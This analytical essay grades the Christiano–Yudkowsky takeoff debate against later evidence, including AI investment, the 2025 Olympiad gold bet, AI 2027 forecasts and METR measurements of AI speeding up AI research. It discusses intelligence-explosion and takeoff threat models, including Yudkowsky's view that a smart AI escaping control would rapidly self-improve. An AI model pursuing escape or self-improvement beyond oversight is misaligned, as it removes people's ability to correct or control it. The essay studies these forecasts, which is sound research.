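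By 2023 Christiano was arguing that rising AI revenue already favoured slow takeoff, because his theory practically required it and the fast view did not. The best evidence of what the fast side expected is what Yudkowsky said in 2021 about spending. Investment has clearly passed the cost of a TSMC factory, around $20 billion. It has probably passed his $50 billion mark too, since OpenAI and its partners announced plans in January 2025 to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. They have not spent all of that, and the data centres also serve ordinary customers. If such spending favours Christiano only weakly, meaning it was one and a half to two times likelier on his view, he gains between 0.6 and 1 bit of evidence.

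This is Christiano's best economic prediction by the checklist. He made it in advance, and it follows from his belief that weaker AI will be valuable. Yudkowsky described the full version, with trillions in both investment and revenue, as "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model.

Christiano did worse on the order of events. Yudkowsky pressed him to name things that would not happen before world output had doubled in four years, and one of his answers was automated researchers that could do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input. AI agents can now carry out many experiments of that kind from start to finish. Christiano had allowed that such things might appear at the start of the four years. But if 2026 is the first of those years and output grows by 3.3%, it would have to grow by about 25% in each of the next three to double in time. Yudkowsky had said that his view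 allowed AI to do interesting things that Christiano's ruled out, because the economy would not adopt most of what AI could offer. Unless growth rises very soon, this prediction favours Yudkowsky.

AI now settles open problems in mathematics while the world economy grows at its usual rate. Christiano said something similar, AI that looks very smart but adds little value, would be one sign that he was in Yudkowsky's world. He also said this sign would need a lot of work to make precise, and there is no agreement on how much value counts as "little". Another of his signs was slow growth in the AI industry, which has clearly not happened.

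### Coding, chips and architectures

Christiano was right that income from coding assistants would start small and grow, but his numbers were far too low. GitHub Copilot, which ran on Codex, gained 400,000 subscribers in its first month on sale in 2022. At $10 a month or $100 a year, those subscriptions would bring in $40–48 million a year. Annual doubling from $10 million in 2021 would have reached $320 million by 2026. By February 2026, less than a year after its general release, Anthropic's Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of $2.5 billion a year.

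Someone on the fast side could call Claude Code a jump, and a gradualist could reply that the industry it joined had already been making useful products for several years. Yudkowsky had said that if he were to bet on a product's income jumping, he would choose a lightly regulated one such as Codex. But he also said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. He gets little credit for predicting the leap, since he gave it no higher probability than stagnation.

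Christiano's clearest failed prediction was about Nvidia. He thought the company was selling its processors at about ten times what they cost to make, and predicted that competitors would erode this markup and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Instead, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, rose from about 65% in the year to January 2022 to 75% in the year to January 2025. The company's value rose about ninefold between the conversation and October 2025, while the share price of TSMC, the comparison he suggested, less than tripled. Yudkowsky gets no credit for this because he made no prediction of his own. The failure still counts slightly against Christiano's theory, because he had reasoned that a leader's advantage would shrink once enough money was at stake.

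Christiano also underrated the transformer. In 2021 he thought LSTMs, an older kind of network, would need only about three times as much computing power to match transformers if developers kept improving them. Yudkowsky doubted this, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues later supported him by finding a much wider gap.

They also disagreed, more vaguely, about what GPT-3 lacked. Christiano expected that adding layers, and perhaps changing the training objective, would be enough to reach human level. Yudkowsky predicted that a model able to convince people in conversation that it was smart, perhaps GPT-6, would need at least one major architectural change. Today's leading models are mostly still transformers, and much of their skill at reasoning comes from a change in training, which seems closer to Christiano's forecast. But when Christiano asked for examples of major changes, Yudkowsky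 said a hundredfold increase in how much text a model can take in at once would count. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words, and some current models can take in a million. As Christiano pointed out, the field was already making more than one big change a year by Yudkowsky's definitions, so this prediction could hardly have failed.

### Predictions that are still open

| Prediction | Position in 2026 | What would settle it |
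|---|---|---|
| AI revenue reaches trillions before takeoff (Christiano) | Tens of billions at the leading developers | Revenue passes $1 trillion a year, or takeoff starts first |
| World output grows 10% in some year before a catastrophe (Christiano) | About 3% | A year of 10% growth that is not a recovery from a slump |
| Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one (Christiano) | No sign yet | Growth averaging 19% for four years, or a one-year doubling without it |
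| Growth stays on trend until the end (Yudkowsky) | Consistent so far | The same events, in reverse |
| AI speeds up AI research gradually (Christiano) | AI does a growing share of the work | Dated measurements of how fast the whole field improves |

If growth reached 10%, we would have to see which industries had grown before awarding credit. Yudkowsky said that if AI's spread through the economy clearly caused the growth, he would happily say Christiano's prophecy was coming true. But he also described a case in which the production of computing power quadruples from 2.5% of world output, which raises world output by 7.5% while every other industry stays the same. He said this would feel more like part of a foom, because the extra chips would go directly into improving AI.

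One possible sign would come earlier. Yudkowsky said that if Tesla were preparing to build a factory that could make a complete copy of itself, including its chips and solar panels, the world would clearly be the one Christiano described. Christiano expected such factories before the end, but not before a four-year doubling. If a company built one while the economy was growing at 3%, that would count against both views.

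### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky both gave probabilities for only one bet, which came out of comments they exchanged in November 2021. It was about whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Contestants get six problems over two days, and roughly the top 8% win gold. The AI had to exist before the contest and work under its time limits. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano began below 4% but raised his figure to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025.

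Christiano published these odds in February 2022 and invited Yudkowsky to raise his own, since a bolder forecast would earn more credit. Yudkowsky didn't, and Christiano began treating Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. If Yudkowsky had said 40%, he would have gained 2.3 bits instead of 1 if an AI won gold, and lost 0.6 if none did.

Christiano then wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would not update on a bronze or silver medal, which he thought much more likely. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction but somewhat less.

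In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a specialised geometry system together solved four of the six problems, reaching silver-medal standard, though some took days. The four included problem 6, which very few contestants solved. Christiano had defined the hardest problem as number 6 unless number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics, in which case it was number 3. That exception applied in 2024, and AlphaProof did not solve number 3.

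The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad took place on 15 and 16 July. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's 19 July announcement, which said that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google announced its result two days later, after the contest's official markers had graded it. Both companies' models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, scoring 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold.

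Some of the terms had been disputed. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", which might have allowed a model built after the contest. Early in 2025, Christiano explained on the Manifold prediction-market page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that only that summer's contest could still count, and only for an AI built beforehand. The July results met that condition. A later comment under Christiano's original post reports that the market resolved to yes and that he confirmed the outcome.

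### How much the gold medal should count

Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit, because an AI won gold, even though he also thought this unlikely. A reader who began by trusting them equally and applied the formula directly would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits, and the reader would trust him about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky. No AI solved the hardest problem in 2025, but Christiano's gain from that can't be calculated because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it.

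Christiano's planned change of mind about takeoff was slightly larger. Moving from 30% to 50% changes the odds of a hard takeoff from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 2.33 or 1.22 bits. Together with his 8% for a gold medal, this shows how closely he connected the two:

P(gold | hard takeoff) = 0.50 × 0.08 / 0.30 ≈ 13%

P(gold | no hard takeoff) = 0.50 × 0.08 / 0.70 ≈ 6%

By the same reasoning, a miss should have lowered Christiano's probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 28%. The 1 bit and the 1.22 bits shouldn't be added, because the first compares two forecasters and the second compares two possible futures using only Christiano's own beliefs.

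In the same post, Christiano warned that the bet was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. AI theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and had received little investment, so a jump was possible even on his theory. Success would have little economic importance. He also thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods. One commenter considered a doubling of trust in Yudkowsky far too strong and would have multiplied his weight by only 1.05, an update of 0.07 bits. Christiano largely agreed that this was reasonable, because he and Yudkowsky had each thought about the question for only a few hours.

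His warning and his planned update can both be right. He expected a gold medal to show that engineering effort can produce results sooner than the smooth scaling of AI models would suggest, which would make a hard takeoff more plausible. But the medal came from general-purpose language models, which companies were already spending heavily to improve for commercial reasons, so it seems to be weaker evidence for a sudden leap than a surprise from a small theorem-proving project would have been. The result also meets his condition for a smaller update, since AI won gold in only one of the four years and failed on the hardest problem. If "somewhat less" meant half as many bits, he would now put a hard takeoff at about 40%.

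The gold medal isn't a good example of a novel prediction by the fast view either. A commenter who worked on AI said in 2022 that most people in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, and the Manifold market stood between 40% and 58% soon after it opened. Yudkowsky was closer than Christiano, but many people who didn't believe in foom were closer still. Christiano had wanted Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual opinion, and said he was uneasy holding it himself.

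Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, doubted that even the result was informative. Before the contest, Epoch AI (2025) gave a system like AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold but warned that this might show nothing new, because the medal threshold depends on how well the human contestants do and different problems are hard for AI than for people. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. Chen rated the five problems that the models solved from 5 to 25, and the sixth at 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 in a US contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below.

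In 2022 a former medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest described almost exactly this outcome in a comment on Christiano's post. He wrote that in a favourable year such as 2015, an AI might score 35 points without being anywhere near able to solve the sixth problem, which was on combinatorics. Christiano replied that this was quite plausible. He had already written that most of the probability of a gold medal came from the chance of an easy year among the four attempts.

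Epoch AI's argument is convincing about what the medal added in July 2025, but less so about the bet. Other results had already shown by then that AI could solve such problems, but those results also came sooner than Christiano had expected in 2021. Epoch AI also accepted that the models had become more reliable, since each had only one attempt at a complete proof and made no logical errors in any of the five. AI has since gone far beyond Olympiad problems, so an easy contest does not fully explain why Yudkowsky's higher estimate was right. He was better calibrated about how soon AI would be good at mathematics, but that is a question of timelines, and it is much less clear that his theory of takeoff was the reason.

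Neither man seems to have published a new probability of a hard takeoff since the medals. The 50% in Christiano's post is the probability he said in 2022 that he would adopt, and he said he would change his estimate less if the hardest problem went unsolved.

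## Recent dated forecasts and which part of a takeoff theory they test

There is only one event on which Christiano and Yudkowsky both gave odds. More recent forecasters have published dozens of predictions with dates and numbers, and people have begun to grade them. The best-known set is in *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. The scenario combines the claim that AI improves steadily until it automates AI research with the claim that superintelligence follows within about a year.

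Readers can now check much of the first claim. The fast side and the gradualists disagree about the second, which no prediction about 2025 tests directly.

### The tacking problem

Evidence for one claim can seem to support any other claim joined to it. Philosophers call this the tacking problem. For example, Newton's theory implied that Halley's comet would return. The statement "Newton's theory is true and Atlantis existed" also implied this, because it includes Newton's theory, but the comet's return shouldn't make anyone more confident that Atlantis existed.

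Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will stay on a certain trend until 2027, and a 30% chance that there will be a leap, meaning superintelligence within a year of AI taking over AI research. Suppose too that the two are independent, and that AI does stay on trend.

| Possibility | Before | After AI stays on trend |
|---|---|---|
| On trend, then a leap | 12% | 30% |
| On trend, no leap | 28% | 70% |
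| Off trend, then a leap | 18% | 0% |
| Off trend, no leap | 42% | 0% |
| Total chance of a leap | 30% | 30% |

The trend forecast's success doesn't support her view of takeoff, because the chance of a leap is still 30%. Her full scenario, in the first row, is now two and a half times as likely as before, but so is the gradualist scenario in the second row, so neither earns any credit under the formula. If the trend forecast had failed, the chance of a leap would also have stayed at 30%, since a leap accounted for 18 of the remaining 60 percentage points.

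The result assumes the two claims are independent, and they may not be. If AI stays on trend partly because it is already helping researchers, a leap becomes more plausible. Suppose the forecaster thinks a leap has a 40% chance if AI stays on trend and about a 23% chance if it does not. Her overall estimate still starts at 30%, but it now rises to 40% if the trend forecast comes true. A graded prediction therefore tests a takeoff theory only to the extent that the predicted outcome is linked to the theory's claims in this way, and someone has to argue for that link separately.

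Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true. He added that working through specific hypotheses is still worthwhile, even if a particular one is unlikely.

### AI 2027 after a year and a half

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) scored each quantitative prediction by the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. A quantity that took twelve months to change as much as the scenario predicted for six would score 50%. Averaging the 2025 predictions by category gave roughly 65%. The mean of the 15 individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo did not want to dominate the result. A note from July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5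 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it between 70% and 90%, depending on the metrics and the method.

They graded their own forecasts, and their choices about how to grade changed the result a good deal, but AI progressed more slowly than in the scenario under every version. This is a smaller failure than it sounds, because 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and their median dates were later.

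A result about trends, such as the February grade, can easily be misread as a result about takeoff. In the scenario, takeoff fills the year 2027, so it begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or December 2027 to mid-2029, which matches the dates Lifland and Kokotajlo gave before adjusting for slower growth in computing power and staff. But this calculation also lengthens takeoff from twelve months to about eighteen, although nothing in 2025 measured how fast research goes once AI does it. Lifland and Kokotajlo forecast takeoff's length separately, with medians of about two years for Lifland and one for Kokotajlo.

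| Prediction | Outcome so far | What it tests | Would a gradualist have agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents are impressive but unreliable, and few people use them (2025) | Right | Near-term ability | Yes |
| Coding agents begin to transform programming (2025) | Largely right | Near-term ability | Yes |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals (late 2025) | The lead among US companies was 0–2 months | Locality | Hanson would have expected a smaller lead |
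| China brings its AI projects together (mid-2026) | No sign of it | Politics | Neither side's theory covers it |
| AI makes AI research steadily faster (2025 onwards) | Behind schedule in August 2026, ahead by November | The disputed mechanism | Yes, in outline |
| Superintelligence arrives within about a year of automated coding (2027) | Open | Takeoff itself | No |

The forecast about the leading company's advantage has given the clearest result so far on a disputed part of takeoff, and it counts mildly against fast takeoff theories. The evidence is weak because the scenario used one fictional company partly to avoid singling out a real one. A small lead in 2025 also doesn't rule out a large one later, when being a few months ahead could matter much more.

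### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers. Half of the forecasters expected machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030, so the group leaned towards short timelines. The survey included five benchmarks related to AI research.

| Benchmark | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
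|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, around the time of the survey, which immediately raised some of the starting scores. The FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%, so forecasters who knew this had less far to extrapolate than the table suggests. Even so, the median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were very close to the actual results. The worst miss was on Cybench, where some forecasters reasoned from the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend in scores.

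None of these questions was about takeoff, and a gradualist who extended the trends would have given much the same answers. RE-Bench comes closest, because its tasks are ones AI researchers actually do. But those tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, unlike research on a company's millions of lines of code, so Epoch AI warned against taking a good score as a sign that AI can automate research. Another question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' autonomy, which covers self-improvement, from low to medium. The median forecaster gave this a 65% chance, and it happened, but a medium rating is still far from a takeoff.

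Survey respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores imply for timelines, as Lifland does with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize.

The forecasters were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. That fits Christiano's view that weaker AI will be valuable, but Yudkowsky had made no competing forecast.

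Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that people less immersed in AI generally expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Most of those who expected too much were leaders of AI companies, and what they predicted within six months usually took between six and eighteen. These errors are about timelines. They don't clearly vindicate Yudkowsky's complaint that AI keeps surprising people who reason from trends, because *AI 2027* expected too much progress over much of the same period.

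### Aschenbrenner's essay and a sceptic's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that an intelligence explosion would follow. Two years later, three of his eight main predictions were on track, one looked wrong, two were open and two were too early to judge.

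The three successes were about trends that Christiano could have predicted. AI models were outperforming college graduates on many kinds of office work, investment in AI had grown even faster than he expected, and "effective compute" was growing about tenfold a year. That figure combines roughly threefold growth in computing power with roughly threefold growth in the efficiency of algorithms.

Aschenbrenner's failed prediction was about locality. He expected open models, which anyone can download, to fade, leaving American companies with a durable lead based on secret algorithms. By mid-2026 the best open models trailed the best proprietary ones by three to six months. That gap may matter a great deal during takeoff, but a lead that competitors can close in half a year is hardly durable. The prediction failed for the reasons Hanson gave in 2008, when he argued that advances spread. Nobody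 can yet grade the two predictions most directly about takeoff: an intelligence explosion in 2027–29 and a decisive advantage for whoever leads it.

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the programmer Taylor Lunt predicts that at the end of 2027 AI will be "still not meaningfully self-improving" and will not outperform most AI researchers or programmers. He also expects people to widely accept that language models have reached a plateau. He argues that these models are good at recall and step-by-step logic but lack a deeper kind of thinking that makes new connections. He attributes this lack to their design, in which information passes through a fixed number of layers and the model keeps little between one word and the next.

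Lunt's forecast runs to the end of 2027, but part of it already looks wrong. He thought AI would not produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident, and it now settles open problems in mathematics. This failure doesn't help us choose between the takeoff theories, because Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected AI to become far more capable than Lunt did.

Lunt's criticism of *AI 2027* has held up better than his predictions. He found that its takeoff forecast depends on estimates of how long people would need to get from each kind of AI to the next. *AI 2027* put the step from an AI that matches the best human researchers to one far beyond them at 19 years of human work. If AI makes research 25 times faster, that step takes about nine months. At the same speed, it would take under a month if people would need 1.9 years, and more than seven years if they would need 190. Lunt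 objected that the 19-year figure was guesswork. No benchmark score from 2025 could have been used to correct it, so the grading added no support for that part of the forecast.

### Time horizons

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, developed a measure called the time horizon that is somewhat closer to the disputed mechanism. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the longest tasks the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. In March 2025, METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put the doubling time at four to four and a half months. Horizons would grow about threefold a year at the older rate and six- to eightfold at the newer one.

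A change in training methods explains at least part of this acceleration, so it may not be the start of a takeoff. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index of general ability have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. The rate of improvement rose once and then stayed roughly constant, whereas a feedback loop would keep raising it. Epoch AI also cautions that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

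Time horizons are also hard to connect to any theory of takeoff. Lifland and Kokotajlo used two models to estimate what the 80% horizon should be at the end of 2026 if AI progressed at the speed of the *AI 2027* scenario. The model they had used for *AI 2027* gave about three working weeks, while their newer model gave about a year, some seventeen times longer. A measured horizon of two months would therefore be ahead of schedule on the older model and behind on the newer one. By August they preferred to forecast from other measures, partly because it was unclear what horizon, if any, would mean that a company no longer needed human programmers.

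### How much AI speeds up AI research

Their preferred measure was uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the people using it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. In the simple version of their method, the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift in coding at 2 in August 2026, expected the excess to double every five months, and thought an uplift of 20 would correspond to full automation. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so full automation would arrive in May 2028.

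The starting figure was very uncertain. A METR study of programmers had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average answer of 4.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining research inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR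 had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from two sources, more computing power and better software. If c is the growth from computing power and s the growth from software, then doubling the total while c stays the same requires software progress to speed up by a factor k:

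c + ks = 2(c + s), so k = 2 + c/s

If the two sources contribute equally, k is 3. If computing power contributes half as much as software, k is 2.5. Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power is fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making software progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas become harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which is close to Cotra's figure, but the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour counted for two-thirds instead of half, the range of four to nine would fall to roughly three to five.

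Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In their most aggressive model less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect this large by November was below 4%. They now think AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

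The forecasts in *AI 2027* for general AI progress and for AI research uplift have fared differently. In August, its forecasters judged AI to be behind schedule on most measures and further behind on research uplift. By November, uplift appeared to be ahead of schedule. Anyone who used the general grade of 65% or 75% to judge the claim about AI research would have been misled.

A forecaster on the fast side who had published a 20% chance of the same result would have gained at least 2.3 bits over the August model, with its 4% figure. None of the published forecasts described here was of this kind, so the model loses credibility but no rival takeoff theory gains any.

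*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) is OpenAI's first report of its own measurements. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every workday of human labour. But people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and people still set the priorities.

The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that the share of tasks agents complete unaided, among those that would take a person two to four hours, rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. These shares are averages, and success varies widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running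 a trained model.

The share of research tasks that agents complete is a poor guide to the speed of research. Suppose every task takes equal time, all are necessary, and people spend no time on those that agents complete. If agents do a fraction f of the tasks, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). This factor is 1.3 at 23% and 1.9 at 46%, but it would be 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%, so a steady rise in the share produces a late surge in speed. If 5% of the work always needs people, however, the factor can never exceed 20. OpenAI similarly warns that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks.

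### The curves each view predicted

| View | Expected effect of AI on the speed of AI research | What its author wrote beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Little before a threshold, then a very steep rise | The general shape, with no figures for the period before takeoff |
| Christiano | A smooth rise from small effects to large ones | The general shape, in 2018 and 2021, with no figures for the speed-up |
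| Hanson | Gains that spread across many projects | The general claim, in 2008 |
| *AI 2027* | A steepening rise, to 5 times with superhuman coders and 25 times with superhuman researchers | Dated figures in 2025 and a revised model in August 2026 |
| Lunt | Almost none by the end of 2027 | A dated statement without figures |

METR's result fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. AI that still needs people to direct it already has a substantial effect on research, which Christiano expected and Yudkowsky did not. But neither man gave figures, so we can't measure the strength of this evidence in bits. A defender of Yudkowsky could also reasonably reply that a nuclear pile multiplies neutrons from an outside source even below the critical point. It does so by a factor of 1/(1 − k), where k is the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to. The factor is only 2 at k = 0.5,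 but it grows without limit as k approaches 1. A modest speed-up is therefore compatible with a threshold ahead, though this defence would be accommodation, since Yudkowsky didn't predict the speed-up.

The next measurements could be more informative. In one version of their analysis, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. The excess over 1 would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it grew by the same factor again, the speed-up would be about 3.5 in May 2027. A much higher figure would suggest that each gain is making the next one come sooner, as the fast side expects, and a much lower one would suggest bottlenecks. To test the claims about locality, someone would also have to measure whether other companies are accelerating at the same rate as Anthropic.

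## How each side explained results it had not expected

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano have each explained unexpected results by changing an auxiliary assumption. Anyone can do this, so it counts little against them. Lakatos judged such a change by whether it led to a new prediction that came true. Astronomers met this standard when they predicted Neptune from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, but not when they predicted Vulcan from irregularities in Mercury's.

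### Capable AI without self-improvement

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky's main argument for rapid progress was recursive self-improvement. AI has since become far more capable without it. Companies trained neural networks of fairly simple design on more data with more computing power, and until recently people did nearly all the work of improving them.

Yudkowsky discussed this in 2021 with Ngo, who thought the early writings had relied too heavily on a powerful abstraction and neglected how messy such abstractions become in the real world. In their published transcript, Yudkowsky replies that messiness alone doesn't show which way events will depart from a theory. He admits to a different kind of mistake, which he calls a correct argument about the wrong subject matter. He thought it was close to the pattern he calls the Law of Earlier Failure, in which people imagine failing at the interesting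 part of a problem but usually fail at some duller point before it. For example, a start-up may worry about how its app will cope with a million users, then collapse because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. Yudkowsky had concentrated on self-improvement as his most powerful answer to Hanson, and had missed a more boring way in which Hanson's objections could fail. Developers could make progress on a problem by using 10,000 of Google's AI chips on it.

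Ngo replied that the argument relied on an unstated premise: that nothing else would break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. He said that with this premise included, the argument was simply incorrect. Yudkowsky agreed and added that people should learn to state such premises out loud. Ngo then argued more broadly that someone told in 2008 that AI was about to go through a surprising revolution should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding AI risk, even without knowing what the revolution would be.

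Ngo seems right about this. The unstated premise in Yudkowsky's protective belt was false, but that did not refute his claim about what self-improvement can do.

Yudkowsky also told Ngo that people had misunderstood the role of self-improvement. He said he had always meant it as how an already capable AI would become much more capable, not as how AI would reach human-level generality. On that reading, the original argument is unaffected, and a sufficiently smart AI that escapes control will still foom.

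The record only partly supports Yudkowsky. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he had already described self-improvement as most of his argument for foom, but added that fast gains were possible without it. Elsewhere, though, he wrote that he could now imagine AI scaling to somewhat above human level without self-improvement or the other tricks he had thought necessary. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, his institute was asking on its website in 2006 for money to create a recursively self-improving AI. This suggests that he once expected self-improvement to play a larger part, though a defender could say that the institute's AI would have had to pass the threshold too.

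The threshold does lead to a prediction, but people can test it only very late. Yudkowsky is confident of a foom once AI is well above the level of John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician, and less sure the further below that level it is. He has also warned that he is not claiming AI must get that far before it fooms. An AI as good as a strong human researcher could therefore foom or fail to foom without contradicting his view.

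He also concluded from the success of scaling that AI might plausibly spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence. This has happened, but the gradualists had expected it all along and with more confidence, so it doesn't improve his record relative to theirs.

Scaling is also relevant to Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution. In a conversation published by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Cotra asked what would change if humans differed from chimpanzees mainly in brain size. Yudkowsky said that would be a very different world, in which evolution had kept adding more of the same with predictable returns and intelligence was less dangerous. He rejected the idea because elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours, and because large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains more easily than our ancestors. He thought extra size became useful only after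 the brain had evolved something like the transformer. Christiano thought the number of neurons was the main difference.

Language models have improved fairly predictably as developers enlarged them, which looks like the world Yudkowsky called less dangerous. He can answer that better algorithms made the extra size worthwhile. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this, since the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with computing power. However, researchers at OpenAI had reported a similar pattern in 2020, so his answer is hard to count as a prediction.

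### AlphaGo Zero

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In October 2017 the company announced AlphaGo Zero, which started without human games or hand-built features and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. It also had a simpler design, using one network to propose moves and judge positions where earlier versions had used two.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero's success supported his view over Hanson's. Hanson had treated accumulated human knowledge as a barrier to rapid gains, yet DeepMind discarded centuries of Go knowledge and the program got better. A single laboratory had pulled ahead without needing components from a whole economy of AI firms. In about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to playing far better than any human, and self-improvement had not caused the gain.

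Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against how fast it would improve. This doesn't refute his argument, because the result could still have surprised Hanson more. If Yudkowsky's view had given such rapid progress a 10% chance and Hanson's had given it 2%, Yudkowsky would still gain 2.3 bits over Hanson. But neither man had recorded a figure, so we have only Yudkowsky's later judgement of how surprised Hanson should have been.

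Hanson replied twice. On Overcoming Bias, he accepted that a small team working in secret can sometimes make a large advance in one product, but argued that such advances are rare and that most of the value comes from many small ones. In a second reply, he wrote that the important question was whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computers have long had simple tools that are superhuman at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more. He added that he had never said people had already found them all. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, in which the details matter more than the architecture.

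Hanson can fairly say that his theory always allowed rapid progress on narrow tasks, but he could classify any future success as narrow too. He reduced this risk by naming the complexity of the strongest and broadest AI systems, even those far below human level, as the evidence that would count. A reader who leaned towards Hanson was more specific, saying that long-run data showing AI becoming more capable without becoming more complex would move him strongly towards Yudkowsky.

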